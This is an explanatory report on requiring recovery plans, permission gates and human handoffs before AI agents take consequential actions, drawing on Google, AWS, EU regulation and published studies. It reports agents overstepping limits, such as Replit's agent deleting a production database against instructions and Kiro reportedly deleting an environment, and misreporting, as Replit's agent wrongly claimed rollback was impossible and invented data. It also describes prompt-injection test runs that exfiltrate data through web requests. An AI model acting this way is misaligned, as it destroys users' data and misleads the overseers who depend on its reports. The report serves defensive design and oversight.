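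The shop picked Sunday at 02:00 because few customers would notice a fault, but the choice is questionable because few engineers are awake then either. In June 2017 a faulty release for Google Home, a voice-controlled speaker, reached all devices on a Saturday, when developers weren't readily available. Half of users' requests failed that weekend. Google concluded that it should have released the software during business hours or paid people to be on call. An agent can work at any hour, so the gate should check that the owner is on duty before the agent starts.

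Someone who has just woken up is also in a poor state to devise a recovery plan. Google warns that stress makes engineers fall back on habit, for example by blaming the week's fourth alert on whatever caused the previous three. Written instructions with a few prepared choices would help Tom more than a general request to investigate.

Waiting can also do harm, because while the shop stays open, customers keep saving addresses and placing orders in a table that may be damaged, and someone will have to sort those out later. Closing the shop at that time loses about 80 orders an hour. That loss seems acceptable once ten minutes have passed without an answer, but shutting off access to a hospital's patient records would be far too harmful, so read-only access might be the better default there.

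### What the agent hands over

Google's AI Operator hands an incident to an engineer when it can't find the cause or when the case falls outside its safe limits. It also posts a summary of its investigation in the company's incident system so that the engineer doesn't have to start again. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also describe a "Red Button" that lets engineers pause all agent activity, block new actions or withdraw agents' permission to act alone. The person who takes over needs a similar control, because a report is of little use if the system keeps changing while they read it.

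Prepared information seems to speed up repairs. When Google gave engineers an AI-written hypothesis about the cause of an incident, with steps for checking it, the average time to contain the damage fell by 10%. That figure doesn't come from handoffs, though, and an agent whose plan has just failed may provide less reliable information.

A complete history is too long to read at three in the morning. Google recommends keeping the most important information at the top of the incident document. O'Reilly's *Example Incident State Document* opens with a short summary, the status and the names of those in charge, and later lists the conditions for closing the incident. With invented figures again, the shop's agent could hand over this:

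| Part | Report at 03:00 |
|---|---|
| Needed now | Someone to finish the rollback before the courier export at 05:00. |
| Actions taken | 02:00 to 02:31, moved all rows to layout 8. At 02:40, after five minutes of checkout errors at 3%, the gate stopped the agent's writes. |
| Current state | Shop open on layout 8, checkout errors still 3%, export on hold. An incomplete copy in layout 7, about 265,000 of 412,000 rows, is on the same disk. |
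| Tried | Two restores of the 01:00 snapshot. Each stopped after nine minutes because the disk was full. |
| Not tried | The copy on the spare server, restored by Tom Reid at 01:30. |
| Uncertain | Why the disk filled up. Whether addresses that customers saved after 02:00 are correct. |

Tom can see from this that a third attempt would fail the same way. The snapshot is probably sound, since it worked on the spare server. He can clear some space or copy the table from that server, and he still has time for a 25-minute rollback before the courier export.

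The agent is most likely to make mistakes in the line on uncertainty. In the failed runs examined in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, agents often had evidence against their own beliefs and never mentioned it. The gate should therefore fill in the actions from its own log and the current figures from the monitoring system, with the time of each measurement. The agent's explanation can follow under a separate label.

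Google's system also assigns someone to track how far the affected system has moved from its normal state, so that the team can restore it afterwards. In the shop's case, that means releasing the export and deleting the incomplete copy. Without this tracking, the team may forget to send the courier's list, and the courier may still be waiting for it on Monday.

### The Replit agent that ruled out a rollback

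In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had told the agent to make no changes without permission. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of his. He tried the rollback anyway, and on 19 July he posted that it had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

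SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* calls the agent's answer deception, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollbacks. Lack of knowledge is enough to explain a confident wrong answer. The right answer was already public in Replit's own description of the rollback, which The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes as including "any database changes". Lemkin told Fortune he would now challenge such a claim from the agent.

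Replit responded by giving the agent access to the documentation and separating development databases from production ones. The two kinds of database now have different recovery methods. Replit's *Data recovery* describes checkpoint rollbacks for development databases and point-in-time restores for production, with seven days of history on one of its plans. Someone who remembered only how Lemkin got his data back could start with the wrong method, so the owner's instructions need rechecking before each large change.

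The owner needs evidence that doesn't pass through the agent. Tom should be able to open the backup account himself, see the snapshot and read the provider's instructions for restoring it. He should also compare the restored rows with the snapshot, because a row count could miss invented data. Lemkin reported that the same agent had covered up faults with invented data and created a database of 4,000 fictional people.

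Telling the owner to be sceptical probably won't be enough. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) draw on accidents in cars, aircraft and air defence to warn that excessive trust in automation can lead otherwise knowledgeable people into obvious errors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cites a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled even doctors trained in AI literacy. Sánchez suggests that clinicians form their own hypothesis before consulting the system, but this remedy is untested. A handoff report could encourage the same habit by placing the measurements above the agent's diagnosis.

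### Facebook's engineers without a way in

On 4 October 2021 Facebook had people who could repair its network, but they couldn't reach it. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that the trouble began during routine maintenance of its backbone, the network that connects its data centres. An engineer or a program issued a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity, but it disconnected the entire backbone. A tool that checks such commands should have blocked this one but had a bug.

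A health check then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers announce to the rest of the internet how to reach them. They withdraw that announcement if they lose contact with the data centres, because this is treated as a sign that their own connection is faulty. With the whole backbone down, they all withdrew it, so the rest of the internet couldn't find them even though they were still working.

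Engineers couldn't use their normal remote access, because it depended on the network they had to repair. Their out-of-band access, a separate route for emergencies, was also down. The loss of DNS had also broken many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages. Facebook sent people to the data centres, where strict security delayed their entry and the routers were hard to modify even by hand. Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, wrote that the outage lasted about six hours.

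A plan listing these engineers as handoff owners would have looked excellent, but nobody had checked whether their access would survive the failure they were supposed to repair. The shop can test this by having Tom log in from home over a mobile connection before the agent starts. His pager mustn't depend on the shop's mail server, and his login to the backup account mustn't depend on a company directory that the agent is about to change.

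AWS says the most common and most dangerous failure is storing emergency instructions on the infrastructure they are meant to work around. It recommends keeping them somewhere independent of the agents, with offline copies for the people on call. Most of Google's reliability teams keep their incident records in Google Docs, but the team responsible for Google Docs takes this precaution and uses Google Sites. AWS also recommends that the instructions state when automated work may resume.

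Emergency access makes a system less secure. Facebook defended its strict controls after the outage, arguing that better protection every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. An agent might also find and use the emergency credentials. The PocketOS agent deleted a database with a token it had found in an unrelated file. The shop should keep Tom's emergency credentials where he can reach them during an outage but the agent never can, such as on a hardware key in his desk at home.

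### Whether people can still do the work

If an agent handles every routine fault, the people who back it up get little practice and then receive only the cases it couldn't solve. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983. One of her points, as Nash (2024) summarised it in a talk to reliability engineers, is that fixing a system is likely to take more knowledge than running it normally. Another is that designers train operators to follow instructions, then rely on those operators to handle situations the instructions don't cover.

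Google made much the same argument in its first book on site reliability engineering. As automation takes over daily work, operators get out of practice and their understanding of how the system behaves becomes less accurate. The manual controls may also disappear, because nobody maintains unused functions. To keep engineers in practice, Google at the time sized its teams so that each engineer was on call at least once or twice a quarter, and it also ran role-played outages and an annual disaster exercise.

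Papapanagiotou and colleagues, writing about Google's current practice, by contrast call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual intervention skills artificially when manual intervention can't keep up with the scale of the work. They want engineers to design the limits on agents and prepare the examples Google uses to test them. This is reasonable for routine repairs, because a person who restarts servers by hand once a month only to stay in practice learns little that helps in an unfamiliar outage.

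But their design still sends an engineer the incidents that AI Operator can't diagnose, which require the deepest knowledge of the system. They report that engineers make repairs faster with AI assistance, but they give no measurements of how well engineers handle incidents that an agent couldn't resolve. Their argument for letting manual skills go is therefore based on scale, not on a test of the consequences.

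The closest measurements come from medicine, and they conflict. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who routinely used AI in colonoscopies (bowel examinations) to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared results before and after, so other changes over the same period could explain some of the fall.

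Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
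| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in skill once the AI was gone, but their result doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the last phase and the first was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, not far from the drop in the other study, although the two studies counted different things.

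Neither study closely matches an engineer's situation. The doctors still performed every examination themselves, and the AI only pointed out possible growths. An engineer whose agent handles whole incidents may go months without working on the system, so the loss of skill could well be greater, though nobody appears to have measured it.

Facebook's restart is modest evidence that practice helps even when the drill doesn't match the event. Power use in individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and switching everything back on at once could have damaged equipment or caused new crashes. Facebook had never rehearsed the loss of its entire backbone, but it says its "storm" drills, in which it takes a service or a whole region offline, taught staff how to bring the load back gradually.

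A sensible compromise is to let people forget the routine repairs but keep them in practice at stopping the agent, finding out what state the system is in, and restoring it from a backup. Those tasks are much the same whatever the agent was doing. AWS recommends that staff walk through the instructions every quarter and carry them out in a test environment twice a year. The shop's plan already requires a trial restore before the migration, which provides some of this practice with little extra work. Tom and Nadia should take turns doing the restore by hand, even if the agent could do it faster.

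Sometimes the manual procedure no longer exists, or nobody available can follow it. The owner can then stop the agent and close the shop, but can't restore anything. The plan should state this, and the gate should treat any action whose recovery depends on the owner as irreversible.

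## Making the plan a condition of acting

By Friday evening the shop has a complete plan for its customer table, and Tom Reid has agreed to be on call. But neither prevents the agent from starting on Saturday instead, or from running a different program on Sunday. The gate prevents both by controlling the only login that can change the customer table, which it lends to the agent after a series of checks.

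### The customer table at the gate

The checks begin two days before the migration:

| Time | What the gate does | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | Checks that every field has an entry of the right kind | Whether the entries would catch a real fault |
| Sunday, 01:30 | Confirms that the snapshot exists and that the trial restore matched | Whether the snapshot covers everything the migration affects |
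| 01:40 | Compares the dry run with the plan | Whether the simulated result is what the shop wants |
| 02:00 | Compares the agent's command, program and target with the approved ones | Whether a deviation is harmless |
| 02:00 | Issues a login for the customer table only | How narrow the login can be without blocking the work |
| 02:00 to 03:30 | Runs the timer and watches the triggers | Nothing, unless the rollback fails |
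| Afterwards | Logs the outcome | Whether the next plan needs different limits |

A check for empty fields is easy to write, but the Department of Veterans Affairs' back-out criteria, "to be determined", would pass it. A gate that required every trigger to have a measurement, a limit and a period would reject them. The gate can also run the success query on last Sunday's data, because a query that returns nothing for last Sunday will probably return nothing this Sunday either.

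The gate can also add up the times in the plan and reject it if a failed rollback would leave too little time before the courier export. This works only if someone has listed the export, because a forgotten dependency leaves no empty field for the gate to detect.

For the snapshot, the gate should get the identifier, time and row count directly from the backup account, not from the agent. It can also try to open that account with the agent's login, and continue only if the attempt fails. The developer of the *Revoco* package calls a plan that exists but can't run a *phantom rollback*, perhaps because the snapshot failed or the undo command lacks a value it needs. The package counts how many of its claimed rollbacks it could actually carry out. It also stops treating an action as reversible when the last test of its undo has failed or is too old.

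*Revoco* checks whether its rules allow an action before it takes a snapshot, so that it doesn't read production data for a request it is about to refuse. The shop has the same reason to get the plan approved on Friday, before anyone copies 412,000 home addresses for a migration it might reject.

The dry run can use the spare server, where Tom has already restored the snapshot. The program should change 412,000 rows in the customer table and none anywhere else. If it also changes 9,000 rows in the orders table, either the plan or the program is wrong, and the gate stops it. The dry run needs a login that can't write to production, because a command that looks like a simulation may make real changes. The Prisma command that wiped a live database was supposed to compare two layouts. A dry run on a copy can't show how the checkout page behaves while the real table is changing.

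On Saturday the agent might find and fix a bug in the migration program. The fix may be good, but nobody has reviewed it. The gate can detect the change if the approval includes a *hash* of the program, a short code computed from the program's contents that changes when any character does. Since the gate can't determine whether the fix is correct, it sends the new version to the person who approved the old one. It also checks that the target database's identifier matches the one in the approval and, finally, that nobody else has started changing the same table.

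The temporary login limits where the agent can write but not what it writes. An agent with access only to the customer table could still give every customer the same postcode. The limit also fails if the agent can find another login, as the PocketOS agent did in an unrelated file. Agents that operate a computer through its screen are even harder to restrict. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, notes that such an agent can do whatever a person can do with a computer and a browser. The gate then has to interpret clicks and keystrokes instead of checking a request to write to a particular table. For consequential actions, it is safer to allow only requests that name the tool and the target.

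The timer starts when the gate issues the login. The database should enforce the login's expiry itself, so the agent loses access at 03:30 even if the gate has crashed. But a crashed gate can't start the rollback, so a separate monitor has to page Tom when the gate stops responding.

The gate makes one log entry before it issues the login and another to record the outcome. If Tom finds only the first, he knows the table's state is uncertain. The log should include refusals too. *Revoco* records them because a log of only successes wouldn't show that an agent had tried a forbidden action forty times.

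Checking each action separately can still let a harmful series through. In one of the developer's simulations, an agent tries to make six irreversible bank transfers while a careless person approves everything. A detector that looked for a burst of such transfers let four through, because it needed several as evidence of a pattern. A ceiling on the total irreversible risk under one grant of authority let two through, and a lower ceiling let one through.

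### Who checks the plan

The agent shouldn't make the judgments in the table's last column about its own plan. It could pass every formal check with a trigger of 50% checkout errors, which would almost never fire. It could also honestly mistake the production database for a test database, enter the wrong description in the plan, and then act on it. The plan and the action would match, so the gate wouldn't catch the error.

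*Revoco* describes a mistake of this kind. Its developer wrote both the rules for undoing actions and the tests of those rules, using the same invented names for the tools' settings in both, so the tests passed. The developer then added tasks that AI models had carried out in another project, with the tools' real settings. One tool for inserting data expected the location of a database file where the developer had assumed a table name, so the undo for that tool could never have run. At first, the software raised false alarms on 16.2% of the harmless tasks.

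At Google, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, the agent that writes program code must be strictly isolated from the agent that defines the tests or reviews the result, so that the two don't share a bias. Isolation helps little, though, if both agents start from the same false description of the system, so a reviewer should look up the target, the dependencies and the usual error rate in the systems themselves.

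At the shop, Nadia Khan could review the plan, because she knows the software and didn't write the plan herself. One good method is to invent a fault and look for the line in the plan that would catch it. Suppose the program leaves the postcode in the street field. The three new fields, read together, still match the old address, so the row comparison passes, and checkout still works. Only the trial courier export would fail. If the agent has left that export out of the plan, Nadia has found a gap that a check for completeness would miss.

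### AWS Ops Agent

AWS Ops Agent, formerly DevOps Agent, investigates faults in a customer's cloud systems, suggests repairs and can carry them out. According to AWS, the agent proposes the exact operation, the resource it will change and the rollback steps, and nothing runs until the customer approves. The agent checks that the action is safe to apply, runs it and confirms that the problem is gone. AWS records each action in the customer's audit log.

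The agent became able to make changes on 25 August 2026. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested the feature a few days later and quoted AWS's user guide on its permissions. The customer first creates a role, which is a set of permissions that the agent can use. AWS's standard policy for the role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), permits almost every operation on every resource, except those of nine services that mostly manage accounts, identities and access.

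The agent never works with all of these permissions at once. When an operator approves an action, AWS issues temporary credentials with a second, much narrower set of permissions, and the agent can do only what both sets allow:

effective permissions = permissions of the role ∩ permissions for the approved action.

The second set of credentials covers only the approved operation and resources, and AWS builds it from its own list of supported operations. If the operator approves a change to one network route, the credentials can't be used to empty a storage bucket, even though the role would allow that. Each approval also applies to a single paused request, which AWS's *ApprovalAction* identifies by a unique code.

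Some operations remain forbidden even if the role permits them and the operator approves. The agent will not delete resources such as servers, storage buckets or database tables, which AWS expects operators to delete themselves with their own credentials. The agent also will not change the boundaries that limit its permissions. Nor will it start a server or program that has its own role, because it could then act indirectly through that role.

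Takayama tried two repairs in a demonstration system. For the first, he removed the firewall rule that lets an application reach its database. The agent found the cause and planned to restore the rule, but AWS blocked the repair because the operation wasn't on the supported list. In the second, a network route was wrong. The agent asked for approval and added the route, and the application recovered. The trials show that the layers work separately, though two are too few to show how reliable the agent is. The first trial also shows that a short list can block even a very safe repair, such as restoring one known firewall rule.

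The ban on deletions would have stopped several of the accidents described earlier, but it complicates rollbacks. If the agent creates a server that turns out to be faulty, the rollback is to delete it, which the agent isn't allowed to do. The rollback steps in its plan are therefore instructions for the operator, who must be awake to follow them. The ban also doesn't prevent all destruction of data, because the agent can still overwrite values.

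### Google's Actus and the autonomy levels

Google's AI Operator also can't change production systems directly. It has to send its request through a gate that Papapanagiotou and colleagues call Actus, or the Actuation Agent. Although the gate is called an agent, it follows fixed rules, and it applies the same rules to requests from people and from AI agents.

AI Operator chooses from a list of available repairs, such as moving traffic away from a group of servers. Actus turns the request into a detailed plan. It then does a dry run and checks that the action relates to an open incident and whether other actions are in progress. It also assesses the risk under current conditions. Taking a group of servers out of service may be harmless on a quiet night and dangerous when the region is busiest, so the same request can get a different answer a few hours later.

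What happens next depends on the agent's autonomy level. Google distinguishes five levels by who does each part of the work:

| Level | Investigates | Approves | Carries out | Plans further steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Person |
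| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software |

AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. If it requests permission to act alone and Actus detects a higher risk or an unusual state in production, Actus lowers the request to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval. An agent at L4 would handle a whole incident, try another repair if the first didn't help, and roll back a repair that made things worse.

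An agent moves up to L3 only for particular kinds of incident, and only after its answers have matched those verified by human experts often enough to be statistically significant. Google counts a proposal to "roll back" as correct only if it names the exact program and version. The same standard would suit the rollback line of any recovery plan, since an engineer can act on "restart version 3.14" but not on "return to the previous version".

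Google also gives agents separate identities from the engineers who build them. An agent that borrows a developer's login has all of the developer's permissions, and the log can't show which of the two acted. Agents get permissions only when they need them, and automatic rate limits stop runaway loops. After an action, Actus keeps checking the infrastructure to see whether the action succeeded. Engineers can use the Red Button to pause everything in progress.

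Neither company's published description covers all four fields of a recovery plan:

| Field | AWS Ops Agent | AI Operator with Actus |
|---|---|---|
| Prior state | Rollback steps, but no mention of a saved copy | A forecast of the change from the dry run, but no mention of a saved copy |
| Success signal | A check that the problem is resolved | The alert clears within a set period |
| Rollback trigger | No condition set beforehand | No condition set beforehand; if the alert continues, the agent looks for another repair |
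| Handoff owner | An operator approves the action, but nobody is named for a failed rollback | An engineer on call, who receives the agent's findings |

The missing trigger is the most serious gap. When a repair fails, AI Operator investigates again and proposes a new one, so it fixes forward by default. This makes some sense in an incident, when the system is already broken and an engineer is probably watching. The shop's migration starts with a healthy system at two in the morning, so the first sign of trouble should trigger a rollback to the old state.

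Both systems are also designed for repairs, and planned changes need somewhat different checks. Actus would reject the migration because it doesn't relate to an open incident. The shop's gate could require an approved change request instead. A check that "the problem is resolved" doesn't work either, because there was no problem, so the shop has to define what counts as a successful migration.

### The Kiro outage

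In December 2025, eight months before AWS let Ops Agent make changes, another Amazon agent was involved in an outage at AWS. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises a February 2026 Financial Times report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. The agent reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the 13-hour outage that followed mainly affected China. Several employees told the newspaper that this was at least the second recent disruption involving Amazon's AI tools, and one senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

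Amazon rejected the report, blaming user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and arguing that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro normally asks for authorisation before acting, but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected".

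Amazon also disputes the claim that a second event affected AWS, calling it "entirely false" in a public statement. The Decoder quotes Amazon as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which suggests that the incident did happen and that the two sides disagree about whether it counts as an AWS outage.

The accounts of the December outage can be reconciled, since Amazon didn't deny in its statement that Kiro chose to delete the environment. A misconfigured role made the deletion possible and, if the Financial Times is right, the agent then decided to carry it out. Amazon is correct that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. But an engineer asked to make a limited change would be unlikely to start by deleting the environment, so the risk of an overly broad role depends partly on who or what is using it.

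A gate could have stopped the deletion in two ways. Credentials limited to the intended change wouldn't have allowed it, and comparing it with an approved plan would have shown that nobody had asked for it. Writing a recovery plan might also have exposed the flaw in "delete and recreate", which sounds as if it includes its own recovery. Anyone who had to state how long recreation would take, and had tested it, would have learned that customers could be without the service for hours. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which adds the independent check but doesn't by itself require a recovery plan.

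### Rules that bind

For banks, insurers and other financial firms in the European Union, much of the recovery plan is already a legal duty. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, known as DORA, has applied since 17 January 2025. The details are in the European Union's Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, whose Article 17 covers all changes to software, hardware, systems and security settings. A firm's procedures must include:

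- independence between those who approve a change and those who request or implement it
- a record of the purpose, scope, timeline and expected outcomes
- fall-back procedures, with responsibilities for aborting a change or recovering from a failed one.

The regulation separates approval from implementation to prevent conflicts of interest and have changes assessed objectively, according to its explanatory text, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 17 ICT change management* (2024). Regulation Tomorrow reports that a correction in May 2025 amended a different article, on incident policy.

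Article 17 makes no exception for changes made by software, so it also applies when a bank's agent alters a customer database. The article's "expected outcomes" are a weak form of the success signal field, because the firm doesn't have to say how it will measure them. The responsibilities for recovery correspond to the handoff owner field, but the article doesn't ask for a named person. It doesn't require a rollback trigger or a copy of the prior state for each change, although DORA has separate rules on backups. The article doesn't require the approver to be human, so a bank could try to argue that a second, independent agent is enough.

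The article covers changes to systems, so an agent that pays an invoice through an unchanged payment system is probably outside its scope, even though the payment may be harder to undo than a new software version. Firms also need procedures for emergency changes, including approval after the fact, so an agent repairing an outage might act first and get approval later, with whatever safeguards the firm has chosen.

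Other parts of the same regulation affect how a bank would run the gate. Article 21 requires firms to grant only the access a task needs (*least privilege*) and to withdraw it without undue delay once it is no longer necessary. Temporary credentials fit this well. Firms must also be able to identify which user took each action, which is difficult if an agent shares an engineer's account. Central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, must be able to restore critical functions within two hours, so a rollback that takes three hours isn't an acceptable plan for such a function, even if it has been tested.

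One rule could make a trial restore harder, because it allows production data in test environments only in anonymised or similarly altered form, except on specific testing occasions, for a limited time and with approval. A bank that restores real customer records to a spare server every night would need to give that server the protections of a production system or make sure the exception applies. The shop isn't a financial firm, so none of these rules apply to it, though the EU's data protection law still covers the copied addresses.

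The EU's AI Act is broader but less specific about recovery. The closest provisions in the version published in 2024 are two articles on high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, disregard, override or reverse their output, and halt them in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Article 15 requires the systems to be robust, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this.

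These two articles don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems just before they would have taken effect on 2 August, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. The technical standards for compliance are also late, and only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

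Even when they apply, the articles will not require recovery plans. An agent that moves addresses between the columns of a shop's database is unlikely to count as high-risk, however much damage it could do. Reversing an output also doesn't always reverse its effects. A person can overrule an agent's decision to reject a job applicant, but the applicant may have taken another job by then. A stop button leaves the system in whatever state it was in when someone pressed it. For the shop, a halt after 265,000 of 412,000 rows would be safe only if the plan included a way to undo the partial change.

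### Guidance without legal force

Singapore's framework is closer to the idea of a recovery plan, but it is voluntary. The government launched it in January 2026, and IMDA published version 1.5 in May after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework treats the reversibility of an agent's actions as one of the main factors in assessing risk, along with the range of actions available and the agent's autonomy. It recommends checkpoints where a person must approve high-stakes or irreversible actions.

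The framework describes four levels of human involvement. In the first, a person reviews and approves every action. In the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as writing to a database. In the third, it needs approval only for critical steps, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount. In the fourth, it needs no approval, though people may check its work afterwards. The shop's migration would need approval under the first two levels but might not under the third, because it deletes nothing if all goes well. To ensure that it did, the shop would have to define "critical" by what a failed migration could do.

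IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent impractical at scale, so it recommends regular audits of the oversight itself, including how often people overrule the agent and how long they take to respond. If Nadia approved every plan within ten seconds, the gate would record an independent approval each time, even though she couldn't have read the plans.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes both voluntary guidance and security controls that bind federal agencies. Its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organisations have mechanisms for overriding or switching off an AI system that doesn't perform as intended, and that they assign responsibility for using them. These recommendations cover part of the handoff owner's job but don't include a plan before each action.

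NIST's general catalogue of security controls, *SP 800-53*, is more concrete about rollback, although it was not written for agents. For systems of moderate or high importance, federal agencies must keep earlier versions of the configuration so that they can restore them, and must review proposed changes before making them. These controls apply to an agent when it changes such a system. NIST has also begun work on agents specifically. In January 2025 its AI Safety Institute published work on testing how easily attackers can hijack agents. In August 2025 a NIST concept paper proposed adapting the security controls to AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026 NIST asked the public for information on how to secure agents, and in February it started an initiative to develop standards for them.

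## What the requirement costs and what evidence there is that it works

Nobody appears to have published a trial comparing agents that must state all four fields before a consequential action with agents that don't have to, but researchers have tested related safeguards. In *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), limiting agents to a set of bounded repairs and validating each one cut the harm they caused in simulated incidents from 77% to 4%, but those agents didn't write recovery plans. *From Plan to Action* (2026) compared coding agents with and without a plan for doing the work, but the plan didn't cover how to undo it. The studies closest to the requirement show how often a gate would interrupt an agent and what happens to the agent's work when the gate blocks an action.

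### How often a gate would interrupt

Waghmare and Sufi estimated the interruptions by applying their reversibility classes to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The runs came from two public tests of agents, AgentDojo and τ²-bench. In 1,209 of them, the agent did an ordinary task. In the other 949, the data it read contained hidden instructions from an attacker. Software counted the recorded calls at which a gate would have asked a person for approval.

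| When the gate asks | Approvals in 1,209 harmless runs | Attack actions caught, of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Only for high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| For writes but not for reads | 1,895 | 18 |
| By reversibility class, with a check on outgoing data | 1,904 | 29 |
| The same, but web visits count as ordinary reads | 1,891 | 18 |

The classes therefore needed nine more approvals than the simple read/write rule and caught eleven more attack actions. All eleven depend on how the researchers treated web reading. An agent can leak a secret by putting it in the address of a page it requests, so the gate requires approval for web visits once the agent has read any data. If web visits count as ordinary reads, the classes catch no more attack actions than the simple rule. The replay gives a good reason to watch web requests, but it is weak evidence for sorting other actions by how easily they can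 be undone.

The 29 actions are also a selection, because the attack succeeded in 47 runs and the researchers could tie it to a particular call in only 29 of them. They didn't rerun any agent, so nobody answered the requests for approval. A real refusal might have ended the run or led the agent to act differently.

The replay is more useful for estimating how much work and interruption the requirement would add. If every approval required a recovery plan, the agent would write about 1.6 plans per harmless task. Of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an interruption. If a person needed two minutes (an invented figure) to check each plan, checking all 1,904 would take more than 63 hours.

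Saving the prior state should reduce the number of approvals, because an agent may take a restorable action without asking. In the replay, it removed only one approval from the harmless runs and 14 from the runs with an attack, where there is more reason to ask. Those 14 calls may have been harmless, since the gate still caught all 29 attack actions. The simulation allowed saved copies only for additions to private files, so a service that can restore its database writes might avoid far more approvals.

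### What refusals do to an agent's work

Kang and colleagues ran live agents behind their gate, which blocks a call unless it finds a good enough way to undo it. The tasks came from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Each of six models attempted 150 runs in each field, with and without the gate. The table shows how much the gate changed the average reward, which runs from 0 to 1.

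| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Nemotron 9B | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-120B | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

The average improved in 8 of the 18 combinations. The gate helped the four weaker models on airline tasks, but it hurt the two strongest there and most models on retail tasks. On retail, gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. These averages leave out runs that ended in an error, which some models had many of. When the researchers compared only matching runs of the same task, the 95% confidence interval for the change was entirely above zero in four combinations and entirely below it in another four. All six models are weak by current standards, so a gate like this could easily do a current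 agent more harm than good, but six models are too few to establish that.

The reward also doesn't measure prevented harm, only whether the agent achieved the result the task called for. An agent that refunds the wrong order and one that never finds the order can both score zero, although only the first costs the shop money. Blocking a legitimate return lowers the score without preventing any harm. When the right result is to change nothing, a gate can raise the score by blocking everything. Kang and colleagues counted 1,745 blocked decisions, but nobody labelled them as harmful or legitimate.

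In one of their own tests, the airline gate accepted only exact reversals by another tool. The airline catalogue contains no such reversals, so the gate refused almost every change. The average reward for Qwen3 8B rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full gate. Each figure has its own baseline, and the small difference between them is not meaningful. But searching for a way to undo each action added no measurable benefit over refusing nearly everything. A trial of recovery plans therefore needs a comparison group in which the gate refuses equally often without looking at a plan.

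### How rarely researchers measure recovery

*Always-On Agents* covers 435 works published up to June 2026. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 had a rollback mechanism. None reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it took.

The figure of 27 is approximate. When a second person coded 236 of the works, the two coders both marked rollback in 11 of the 19 works that either had marked. The count also combines restoring an agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing an outside effect such as a payment, so work on outside effects is even rarer. The survey covers agents' memory and stored state and may miss research on running cloud services. The STRATUS and AgentRewind experiments did compare agents with and without rollback, but they measured whether the agent solved its task, not how much of its users' data survived.

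### Approvals become routine

People who must approve many actions stop reading what they approve. In a small study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

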